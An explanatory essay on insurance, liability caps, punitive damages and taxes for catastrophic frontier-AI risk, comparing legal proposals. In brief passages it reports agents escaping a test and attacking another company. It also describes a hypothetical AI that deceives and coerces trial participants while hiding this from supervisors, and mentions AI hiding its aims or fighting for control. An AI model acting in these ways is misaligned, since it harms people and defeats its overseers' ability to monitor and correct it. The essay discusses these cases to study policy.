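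Creditors already see some chance that Anthropic won't repay them. Its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. A coal company with that rating would fail the credit-rating test for self-bonding, although it could still qualify based on its financial accounts.

### Independent laboratories compared with Google and Meta

OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, so outsiders can't yet do the same calculation for it. Like Anthropic, it gets nearly all its income from AI. An accident that ended its AI business would leave it with only the cash it had and many suppliers to pay.

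Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which could continue after an AI accident. They could pay a large judgment over several years from those profits, much as BP did after Deepwater Horizon. Google's stake in Anthropic was also worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, but an AI disaster would probably reduce its value just when Google needed to sell.

Victims can reach a parent company's wealth only if the parent itself is liable, not just a subsidiary that does the AI work. Google and Amazon are shareholders in Anthropic, so they would not ordinarily have to pay for its accidents, though they could lose the value of their stakes.

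### Who could pay for losses of $1 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion

Insurers that specialise in AI estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers gain business when developers fear large liabilities, but the middle row of the table is within their range. The first column assumes a start-up with $500 million available to pay claims.

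| Loss | Start-up | Laboratory as rich as Anthropic | Google or Meta, if the parent is liable | Share that $300 million of cover would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Judgment-proof | Can pay | Can pay | 30% |
| $100 billion | Judgment-proof | Can pay if it stays in business, probably not if it closes | Can probably pay over several years | 0.3% |
| $1 trillion | Judgment-proof | Judgment-proof | Probably judgment-proof | 0.03% |

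Anthropic's copyright settlement supports the first row, since the company paid more than $1 billion and remained rich. The entry for Google and Meta in the last row is the least certain. Neither could pay $1 trillion in cash, but if their advertising businesses kept most of their value, victims might recover much of their losses through shares in a reorganised company.

Today's insurance would help most when a small company causes a fairly small loss. If a start-up with $500 million caused $1 billion of harm, $500 million would go unpaid, and a $50 million policy would cover a tenth of that. If a laboratory closed after a $100 billion accident and its victims received $57 billion, OpenAI's level of insurance would cover less than 1% of the remaining $43 billion, and even Trout's $20 billion would cover less than half. For the trillion-dollar loss, $20 billion would cover a little over 2%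 of the unpaid amount.

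## Designs proposed for frontier AI law

A $300 million policy can do little to change the behavior of a developer with more than $100 billion, so the main proposals for frontier AI law try to create cover that nobody sells today. Weil's July 2026 article would make insurers the main judges of whether a developer is safe. Trout's 2024 paper adapts the nuclear rules, and his 2025 article aims the requirement at a handful of companies. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) would put an industry pool and federal reinsurance behind private policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also outlines a scheme with several layers. Its authors include insurers, brokers, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Weil, though they don't all endorse every claim.

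| Proposal | Who must comply | Harm covered | Amount | Accepted instruments | Liability cap | Who checks safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil, 2026 | Frontier developers | Harm to others that private capital can pay for | A minimum that the government sets | Liability insurance | No | Insurers, plus public oversight of extreme risks |
| Trout, 2024 | Frontier developers | Catastrophes | Up to the cap | Insurance, possibly from a mutual | Yes, well above what the developer could pay | Insurers, alongside regulators |
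| Trout, 2025 | A few developers at the frontier | Named catastrophic risks | About $2 billion or more | Highly rated insurers or a mutual, but no captive with a single owner | Optional | One specialised insurer |
| Stetler, 2025 | Frontier developers | Routine losses and catastrophes | Three tiers | Private insurance, then a pool, then federal reinsurance | Not among the three tiers | Insurers, through conditions for joining the scheme |
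| Trout and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier developers | Catastrophes | Layers, with only illustrative sizes | A mutual, insurers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop | Left open | The mutual, with conditions set by the government |

### Insurers in place of auditors

Weil offers his plan as an alternative to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would make the largest developers hire independent verification organisations. These private bodies, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low. They would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years.

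The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which Weil considers the central flaw. He compares verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that lost their reputation in the 2008 financial crisis. Companies issuing securities could shop around for a good rating, so the agencies had reason to be lenient. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, and would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be too dangerous. Weil replies that a government able to second-guess the verifiers would have little need for them.

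The bill also gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused it. A verifier that carelessly approved a dangerous model could lose its licence and reputation, but would not be liable to the victims.

Under Weil's plan, an insurer would do the verifier's job and pay claims if it was wrong. It could employ the same specialists or hire an independent testing firm. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers were solvent, neither of which requires it to judge AI models. Each policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole business instead of a particular model. The insurer would reassess the risk and the price whenever there was a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's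 weights or an unexpected capability.

The developer would receive no immunity in return. Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. This duty matters most for the largest losses. An insurer that sold $20 billion of cover would lose $20 billion whether the accident caused $20 billion or $1 trillion of harm, so its premium wouldn't reflect the difference. Weil accepts that for such losses the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and he would keep public oversight of those risks.

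He expects much of the benefit to carry over anyway, because strong containment and close monitoring prevent both ordinary accidents and catastrophes. His example is the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He blames weak safeguards and failed containment, which could also lead to something far worse. But not every measure helps with both. The shutdown measure in the worked example reduces a loss from $1 trillion to $400 billion. An insurer with a $20 billion policy limit would pay $20 billion either way, so it would gain nothing by rewarding the measure.

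### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

Trout's 2024 proposal starts with a liability rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

The developer would be strictly liable for these events, and victims could not claim against anyone else. It would lose most defences but could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Trout places the liability on developers because they can usually prevent such accidents at the lowest cost, especially as models act with less human direction. That reasoning is weaker when a customer does something reckless, such as giving a model control of a chemical plant without safeguards, because exclusive liability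 would protect the customer from victims' claims.

Compulsory insurance would cover the developer's liability up to the cap. Trout expects insurers to pool their money, since none could carry the risk alone. A pool would have little competition and might overcharge its customers, so he suggests regulating premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer.

### A requirement designed to create an insurer

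Trout's 2025 article compares two ways to write an insurance requirement. The first, which is broad and shallow, would require many developers and businesses that use AI to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, but would let insurers exclude what they like. Insurers would compete to sell these policies, but they would almost certainly exclude catastrophes. If the law accepted insurers with poor financial ratings, insurers might also undercut one another on price. The largest technology companies would use their own captive insurers. Trout thinks such a law would do little, if anything, to improve safety.

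He prefers to require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, with cover of about $2 billion or more for specified catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude biological or nuclear weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, or widespread failures of AI agents, which are AI systems that act with little supervision. The insurer would need a strong financial rating, such as an A from the ratings firm AM Best, and a captive insurer that covered only its owner would not qualify.

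The market probably wouldn't supply this cover. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit, but that they probably wouldn't offer limits well above $500 million. He would use this shortage to push the industry into forming a specialised insurer. Developers could set up a mutual, which would return surplus premiums to them and could borrow their engineers. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association to share a risk that none of them wants alone. Trout expects the association to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents.

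The developer in the worked example could already pay fifty times the $2 billion of cover, so requiring that cover adds almost nothing to what the developer stands to lose. Trout's requirement would therefore have to improve safety through the new insurer's inspections, research and conditions of cover. He also proposes that the insurer search systematically for new threats.

### Schemes with several layers

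Stetler proposes three tiers of coverage. The first is compulsory private insurance for developers, the second is an industry-run pool for recurring but non-catastrophic losses, and the third is federal reinsurance for extreme events. Developers would have to meet safety conditions to take part, and the government could update these conditions as the technology changed.

Stetler's pool covers routine losses, and the federal tier covers catastrophic ones. Developers would therefore have a financial reason to prevent one another's common mistakes, but less reason to worry about a rival's disaster, unless the government later charged them for it. Under the Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, the industry's shared payment begins after a site's insurance runs out.

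Trout and colleagues would have the industry pay for more of the losses from a catastrophe. They don't expect ordinary insurers to provide most of the money, so developers would insure one another through a mutual. Catastrophe bonds could add some money, but they are expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. The government would pay for losses beyond what these private sources cover. In return, it could require premiums, better security or more disclosure. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities.

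Under the same scheme, insurers should exclude some losses from the ordinary policies that businesses buy for AI agents, including losses from a failure at the company that supplied the model. Three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers. The exclusion may be prudent for insurers, but a law requiring only AI users to buy insurance would then fail to cover the accidents for which frontier developers are most responsible.

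### Combining a cap with compulsory cover

Whether a cap helps or harms depends on how it fits with the required cover. The table uses the earlier example of a developer with $100 billion and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The developer can buy containment for $0.2 billion a year, then monitoring for $1 billion, then the shutdown measure for $0.5 billion. The columns for cost and harm assume that insurers have no running costs and price according to risk.

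| Rule | Most that the developer and insurer could pay | Measures the developer buys | Its yearly cost | Expected harm left per year | Measures it buys if the premium ignores safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion cap, no cover | $40 billion | None | $0.4 billion | $10 billion | No premium |
| $300 billion cap, no cover | $100 billion | Containment | $0.8 billion | $6 billion | No premium |
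| $300 billion cap, $300 billion of cover | $300 billion | Containment | $2.0 billion | $6 billion | None |
| No cap, $300 billion of cover | $400 billion | Containment and monitoring | $2.4 billion | $3 billion | Containment |

A low cap on its own makes the developer less careful than it would be without any rule. Containment reduces the chance of an accident by 0.4 percentage points, so under a $40 billion cap it saves the developer an expected $0.16 billion, which is less than containment costs. The $300 billion cap on its own has no effect, because the developer would run out of money before reaching it.

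The last two rows require the same insurance and differ only in the cap. Monitoring costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of an accident by 0.3 percentage points. With the cap, this saves the developer $0.9 billion in premiums, so it doesn't pay for monitoring. Without the cap, the developer would also lose its own $100 billion in an accident, which raises the expected saving to $1.2 billion and makes monitoring worthwhile.

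The difference matters more if insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones. If its insurance covers liability up to the cap, a developer pays the same premium however careful it is, and nothing more after an accident. It therefore drops even the containment it would have bought without any law. Without a cap, it still risks its own money on damages above the policy limit, so it keeps the containment.

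A legislator who wanted a cap could set it at $400 billion, the sum of the required cover and the developer's assets, which would give the same results as the last row. But those assets can grow quickly, so a fixed cap would protect more of the developer's wealth each year unless Congress regularly raised it.

All these results depend on cover fifteen times the maximum Trout thinks one company could buy. With $20 billion of cover and no cap, monitoring would save the developer only $0.36 billion. Prices alone wouldn't make the developer buy monitoring at that scale, so the insurer would have to require it as a condition of cover.

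### Pricing without a record of losses

Schwarcz and Wolff's objection that insurers lack the data to price AI risk applies to all five designs. Weil answers that an insurer doesn't need to know the exact probability of a catastrophe to set a price at which it is willing to take the risk. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses. For AI, they could look at a model's training compute, its test results and how widely customers use it. They would charge more when a developer was hard to assess, which would encourage it to disclose more.

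This answer explains how insurers could offer some cover, but a cautious price may be a poor measure of safety. The premiums Trout heard about are 6–10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05–0.5% for a typical cyber policy. If the yearly chance of a claim is 1%, most of that premium is a charge for uncertainty. Containment that reduced the chance to 0.6% would lower the expected payout by 0.4% of the limit, a difference that could easily be lost when quotes vary by four percentage points.

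Trout therefore emphasizes conditions of coverage as well as prices. An insurer that can't calculate a discount for a safeguard can still refuse to cover a developer without it. Trout and colleagues would also use test scores as a partial substitute for claims records, which soon go out of date because AI changes so quickly. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the one for aviation, and considers this the least expensive of its four proposals. Such a database would help insurers study containment failures, which happen often enough to compare, but they couldn't use it to estimate how often a failure leads to a trillion-dollar loss.

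Insurers and regulators would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over this definition and over how much cover each level of severity requires. Two current texts already set different thresholds. An accident that killed 60 people would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, sets the threshold at 100 deaths, so the same accident would qualify only if it met another of the bill's tests, such as 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage.

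### The cost to smaller developers

Weil argues that an industry able to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford insurance. This is true of the leading developers. If the annual premium were 10% of the coverage limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue for July to September 2026. But a start-up with $500 million would spend 40% of that on the first year's premium.

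The threshold for compliance therefore matters as much as the amount. A developer that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's threshold for hiring a verifier would have averaged about $1.7 billion of revenue a year, and the premium would equal 12% of that. The bill's threshold for duties such as publishing a safety framework is lower, at $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years. For a developer at that level, the premium would equal 60% of its average yearly AI spending.

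Trout would exempt most small developers and suggests that, if the law did include them, the required cover could rise with a developer's activity. His proposed ban on captive insurers would also protect small developers. If the richest companies could insure themselves, too few customers might remain to support an insurer, leaving smaller developers unable to buy the cover they needed.

Exempting developers below a revenue threshold carries a risk, because a company's revenue doesn't limit the harm its model can do. A small company that copied a leading model's methods might build something nearly as dangerous and still be exempt. The rule should therefore be able to cover a small developer if tests find that its model has dangerous capabilities.

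### Whether the risk is insurable at all

Insurers prefer risks with many independent customers, accidental and clearly defined losses, a probability they can calculate and an affordable premium. Frontier AI catastrophes meet few of these conditions, because there are a handful of developers, their models may share flaws, and nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) treats insurability as partly dependent on how cover is structured. A mutual can cover its members' routine losses itself and buy outside protection for larger ones. A reinsurance pool can spread linked losses among insurers, although it would be hard to define which insurers belong in it. Catastrophe bonds can transfer extreme losses to investors, but they still need a workable trigger. A government backstop has the most capacity, but the paper considers it the least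 politically likely option in the near term because no large AI loss has yet forced lawmakers to act.

Trout notes that insurability also depends on insurers' appetite for risk. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that no cover could ever exist, but a developer still can't comply with the law if nobody will sell it a policy. Weil accepts that a high premium may force a company to slow down, but if no insurer offered cover, careful and careless developers alike would have to stop. Trout says that halting AI for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory", so he wants the government to be able to compel insurers to take part.

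A statute should specify what happens if a developer cannot get the required insurance. The rocket-launch rules limit the requirement to the insurance available at reasonable cost, but a similar clause for AI could reduce the requirement to zero. It might be better to let a developer put the same sum in a protected trust until cover became available. Trout opposes accepting a developer's own assets as a permanent substitute for insurance, because nobody outside the company would then have a financial reason to inspect it. As a temporary measure, the trust would at least keep the money available for victims.

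### Insurers' political influence

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to lobby for weaker liability. Trout doubts they would succeed. Lawyers for injured people would oppose them, courts often award more when a defendant is insured, and a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. But that evidence comes from markets with many kinds of defendants, and an AI mutual would combine the political influence of the richest developers.

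He is more concerned that private supervision would leave the government without its own expertise. But insurers have sometimes helped regulators, as when they supported airbags and then lobbied to make them compulsory. The problem is greater for Weil's plan, which relies on the government to monitor extreme risks but leaves most of the technical assessment to insurers. Regulators would therefore need the right to see that work and enough experts to question it.

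### The state of the law

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, the model bill for US states with the 100-death threshold, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, with no cap on damages. It wouldn't require them to hold insurance or reserves, so victims might be awarded damages that no one could pay. For the developer in the worked example, expected liability would remain $1 billion a year, because unlimited liability doesn't increase the funds it has to pay damages.

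The bill does make it harder to escape liability in some of the usual ways. A parent company is also liable if it manages the AI work from day to day. Developers can't use contracts to pass their liability to customers, and those who publish a model's weights remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Each developer that contributed to the dangerous model can owe the full damages, so if a poor company modified a rich company's base model, victims could pursue the rich one. Adding compulsory insurance would make victims more likely to receive the damages they are owed.

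The FRONTIER Act regulates safety through verifiers, fines and emergency orders to suspend a model. Weil thinks Congress could amend the Act to link its verification system to insurance. The amendment would also have to change the immunity clause, because an insurer licensed as a verifier under the present wording might claim immunity from the losses it had agreed to cover.

California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed that session but that similar proposals were likely to return. Such a shield would undercut compulsory insurance, which works only if developers are liable. Connecticut chose a milder version in 2026, a pilot programme with up to five verifiers whose approval helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it.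 Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

In October 2020 the European Parliament called for a law making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to insure, with damages capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of the AI liability directive it proposed in 2022, and it withdrew that proposal in 2025. A frontier developer could have paid either of the Parliament's capped sums from cash in hand, so the Parliament's plan would not have addressed losses that exceed a developer's means.

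## Losses too large for any insurer

Some disasters could leave victims with claims larger than any insurer could pay, however much insurance the law required. American agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million, according to the interviewer Daniel Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. At that value, an engineered disease that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, a hundred times the assets of the developer in the worked example. Claims can reach this scale even without AI. When the drug maker Purdue Pharma went bankrupt, it faced at least $40 trillion of potential claims, according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*. That is more than the American economy produces in a year, though many of the claims might have failed in court.

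Smaller losses can also go unpaid if a flaw in one widely used model produces enough linked claims to bankrupt an insurer, which would leave its other customers without cover. Pricing is also difficult because estimates of the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, so a fair premium could be anything from $10 million to $10 billion. If a disaster destroyed the courts or killed everyone, nobody could bring a claim.

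Insurers can be judgment-proof too. Their premiums ignore harm above their own capital as well as harm above the policy limit:

break-even premium = probability × min(loss, policy limit, insurer's capital)

An insurer with $50 billion of capital could break even by charging about $0.5 billion a year for a $1 trillion policy against a 1% annual risk, because it can't lose more than its capital. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. A regulator could forbid the sale on solvency grounds, but then no insurer could offer the policy. For human extinction, the break-even premium is zero because nobody would be left to claim, so an insurer has no financial reason to check for that danger.

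### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe before one happens, while they still have the money. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss. Weil would have courts add them when a smaller accident reveals that the developer had risked such a catastrophe.

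In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. That is an expected harm of $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million as well as $100,000 in compensation. The developer could pay this, and an insurer that covered such awards would have a reason to care about catastrophes.

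The sum is right only if the smaller accident was bound to happen. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a more general formula for the punitive damages, S, that one victim receives:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the uninsurable harm that a reasonable developer would have expected when it acted.
- CP is the victim's own loss.
- CT is all the harm the developer could be expected to do that a court could make it pay for.
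- EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If halving the expected injury also halves the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If it reduces that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of this measure over all the harm in CT.

The last ratio concentrates damages on accidents like the deceptive drug trial, where better safeguards might also prevent something worse. A developer would owe little or nothing in these damages for a faulty invoice.

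If the trial had a 10% chance of going wrong, the expected harm to participants would be $1 million instead of $10 million. The formula would then raise total punitive damages to $20 billion, so the developer's expected payment would again be $2 billion. The table extends this calculation to rarer accidents, assuming the developer has $100 billion.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages needed | Can the developer pay? |
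|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $20 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $200 billion | No |
| None | No lawsuit | – |

Weil also suggests that juries could base CT on the harm actually done. That would keep the award at $2 billion, but a developer with a 10% chance of being sued would expect to pay only $0.2 billion.

The method therefore becomes less effective as warnings become rarer, and Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that it fails for disasters that come without warning. An AI system that could hide its aims until it was able to achieve them might cause such a disaster. Weil hopes that systems with narrow goals, or failed attempts to seize control, would reveal the danger earlier. He adds that the method can work without a lawsuit, as long as developers expect one.

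American law is another obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to allow a large multiple of the victim's loss. The award in Weil's example is 200 times that loss, so he thinks a change in the law is more likely to come from a statute than from the courts.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects juries' risk estimates to vary so widely that developers might rather spend money on lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks, and before anything has gone wrong. But he wants juries to judge the risk as it appeared before the accident, so they would have to set aside some of what they had learned from it.

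The economist Robin Hanson proposes a more mechanical rule in *Foom Liability*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control.) Damages would be

D = (M + H) × Fᵏ

where H is the harm done, lawmakers choose M and F, and k counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident. The signs include deception, self-improvement and fighting the owners for control. If M is $10 million and F is 4, a $10 million accident with three signs costs the developer $1.28 billion, and a fourth sign raises this to $5.12 billion. Weil objects that the signs aren't simply present or absent and don't all matter equally. Hanson's rule would limit juries' discretion, but nothing ties its result to the size of the risk.

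### Taxing the harm a developer couldn't pay for

A government could instead charge for the risk every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, designed such a tax for deepwater drilling. A firm would be strictly liable for all damage, would have to prove that it could pay for most accidents, and would pay a tax equal to the expected damage it couldn't cover. The developer in the worked example can't pay $900 billion of a $1 trillion loss. If that loss had a 1% chance of happening each year, the annual tax would be $9 billion. If the tax fell as the risk fell, the developer would buy all three safety measures, including the shutdown measure that insurers have no reason to reward.

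To set the tax, Viscusi and Zeckhauser would ask insurers or rival firms to bid to cover a small share of the excess loss, such as 5%. Here that share is $45 billion, so a bidder would want about $450 million a year to cover it. Multiplying that by 20 gives the full tax of $9 billion a year.

However, a bidder with only $20 billion to lose could accept $200 million, which would cut the total charge to $4 billion. The government could fix this by auctioning a smaller share, but not for extinction, because a bidder that expects never to pay would accept any share for almost nothing.

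### Asking experts to set the price

Trout would use a survey of experts instead of bidders. The government would pay the claims against developers and charge them a fee for each large training run. Developers would have to join if they trained models above a threshold of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and the experts would estimate the probabilities.

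Developers know the most about their own systems but would pay less if they understated the risk. Trout therefore proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It works like this:

1. Each expert chooses an answer and predicts what share of the experts will choose each answer.
2. The organiser counts the answers and averages the predictions. The method uses a geometric mean, so the averages needn't add up to 100%.
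3. Each expert receives an information score, the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share for the answer they chose. Answers that are more common than predicted score above zero.
4. Each expert also receives a prediction score. For every answer, the organiser multiplies the actual share by the logarithm of the expert's predicted share divided by the actual share, then adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction loses points.
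5. The organiser adds the two scores and pays the expert accordingly.

Here is an invented result for a question about the chance that a training run leads to a $1 trillion disaster.

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Average prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 50% | 55% | −0.10 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Above 1% | 20% | 10% | 0.69 |

An expert who chose "above 1%" earns 0.69. If they predicted shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, they lose about 0.05 for the errors.

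The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately puts the risk above 1% has probably seen something that also worried some colleagues. The expert therefore expects that answer to be more common than the whole group will predict, so choosing it gives the best expected score. This holds only if the expert believes that most other experts are answering honestly.

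Trout would therefore make sure that most respondents were independent of the developers. He would also fine collusion and ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Developers could still agree to understate the risk, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees.

None of this ensures that the answers are correct, because the organiser never compares them with what happens. Experts who sincerely share a mistake can all get good scores. Raising the estimated probability of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 1% would increase the fee from $1 billion to $10 billion.

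The fee might also fail to reward care. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a plant's power output, but his own sample survey question is about the risk from a model trained with a given amount of compute. Two developers using the same amount would pay the same fee, however well each contained its models. To tell them apart, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, which most outside experts can't see.

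Trout recommends spending the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which matches private contributions. The government adds the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. A project that received $1 million from each of five developers would get $25 million in total, including $20 million of public money, while one that received $5 million from a single developer would get no public money. The formula thus favours research that several developers find useful, which each might otherwise leave the others to fund.

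### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that the rest of the industry pay what one developer can't. He bases this on the state funds that make surviving insurers cover a failed insurer's customers. Developers would pay after an accident, as nuclear operators do under retrospective premiums, but riskier developers would owe more. A formula would estimate each developer's riskiness from its compute, model size and AI revenue.

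Suppose developer A has $100 billion and causes $300 billion of harm. Four rivals would split the remaining $200 billion:

| Rival | Share of the industry's risk, excluding A | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | $80 billion |
| C | 30% | $60 billion |
| D | 20% | $40 billion |
| E | 10% | $20 billion |

Friedman expects rivals to monitor one another to avoid such bills. If A has a 1% yearly chance of causing this accident, halving that chance would save the four rivals a combined $1 billion a year. But B would save only $0.4 billion of that, and each of the others less. If effective monitoring cost $0.6 billion, no rival would pay for it alone, though all four would gain by sharing the cost. Friedman suggests that they could agree on audits and shared safety tools, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary.

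No study tests this claim. The closest precedent is INPO, the reactor owners' inspection body, but the owners probably created it more from fear of a public backlash than because of their small shared liability. Many reactor owners also serve different regions, so they lose little by showing one another their plants. An AI developer would be showing its most valuable secrets to competitors, who could not make it fix the problems they found unless it had agreed to this beforehand.

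Even when developers share liability, their combined money may not cover the harm. If the five developers each had $100 billion, a $1 trillion accident would bankrupt them all, and victims would collect half of what they were owed. One careless company could thus bankrupt four careful ones, and the industry would lose nothing more from harm above $500 billion. To preserve a developer's incentive to be careful, Friedman's simplest version makes the one that caused the accident spend everything it has before the others pay. He would consider exceptions for a developer whose survival might help safety, but these would weaken that incentive.

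### A public backstop

Governments can raise far more money than any industry. When insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which makes commercial property and liability insurers offer it. After an attack that the government certifies as terrorism, each insurer bears losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year. An insurer with $5 billion of premiums and $11 billion of claims would pay the first $1 billion and 20% of the other $10 billion, for a total of $3 billion. The government would pay the remaining $8 billion.

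The government charges insurers nothing in advance for terrorism reinsurance, though it can recover money later through surcharges on policies. Viscusi and Zeckhauser criticise subsidised disaster cover, including this reinsurance, for encouraging risky behaviour. The problem would be worse for AI because a developer decides how to train, test and release its models, whereas an office owner has little influence over terrorists.

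Trout defends explicit public cover because governments can't credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. Taxpayers already carry the risk, so it makes sense to charge developers for it in advance. A copy of the terrorism programme wouldn't charge them in advance, and with its $100 billion limit it would cover at most a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. Trout also concedes that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future.

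### Paying people before the disaster

Nate Soares, an AI researcher who wants states to halt the development of advanced AI, argues in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* that developers who risk human extinction should pay everyone whose life they endanger. He says they should pay now, because a policy that paid out afterwards would be worthless. He compares it to theft when someone risks other people's lives without being able to pay for them.

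The price of extinction risk depends on how one values the world. At $10 million a life, eight billion people come to $80,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then cost $80 billion, and a 1% chance would cost $800 trillion, which is more than anyone could pay.

One commenter on Soares's article instead valued the world at 20 years of economic output and used a forecast of 0.38% for the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100. Spreading the expected loss over 77 years gave a charge of about $100 billion a year. Valuing lives at $10 million each would raise it to about $4 trillion a year. A charge on this scale would stop almost any developer that couldn't show the danger was tiny, which nobody knows how to do.

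Commenters also pointed out that some people wouldn't accept a high risk of death for any sum. One refusal could block a project if everyone had to consent, while letting a majority set the price for everyone would make the payment a tax. Developers might also offer people a share of future wealth, which would cost them nothing today. Soares replied that he was making a point about responsibility and had not designed a workable policy.

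### Licensing or a halt

The October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams concludes that payment is the wrong tool for catastrophes, because insurance, bonds and compensation funds are all based on the assumption that money can repair the harm. It therefore calls for licences, independent tests before release and legal power to stop dangerous work. Insurance would serve only as a condition of the licence.

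Weil accepts that liability leaves gaps that direct rules may need to fill. A foreign developer with no assets in the country could ignore a judgment, and officials running a nationalised AI programme would care little about damages. Private companies may also be unable to keep out a hostile state's hackers, however much they stand to lose. But he doubts that regulators can write rules to make very capable AI safe, because nobody yet knows how to make such AI safe. Short of a worldwide ban above some level of capability, he would rather charge developers for the risk and let them look for solutions.

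That is a good argument against detailed safety rules but a weaker one against licensing. A licensing agency doesn't need to know how to make a model safe, because it can refuse permission until the developer provides convincing evidence of safety. It would sometimes block useful and harmless systems, so for ordinary accidents a price is better because it lets valuable projects go ahead. For extinction, the prices above range from affordable to impossible depending on a probability that nobody can measure, so whoever set the price would in effect decide whether the project could proceed.

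A high insurance requirement could have much the same effect as refusing a licence. A LessWrong reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, at first describes his rule as close to a total ban, but then argues that it is better than a pause. It recommends $10–100 billion of cover for the most ambitious developers. $100 billion is five times what Trout thinks one company can buy.

Supporters of liability can reply that precautions against ordinary accidents also make catastrophes less likely, an argument Weil makes for compulsory insurance. Hanson agrees, because he expects each extreme scenario to have many milder versions.

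Weil uses a measure called EP for how much the risk of catastrophe falls when ordinary accidents are reduced. If halving ordinary accidents also halved the risk of catastrophe, the developer's $10 billion of expected harm would fall to $5 billion. With an EP of 0.2, it would fall only to $9 billion. Containment that halved ordinary accidents could plausibly bring expected harm close to $5 billion, because it restrains a model whatever the model's objective. A filter that blocks bad medical advice would prevent lawsuits but wouldn't reduce the risk of a model escaping.

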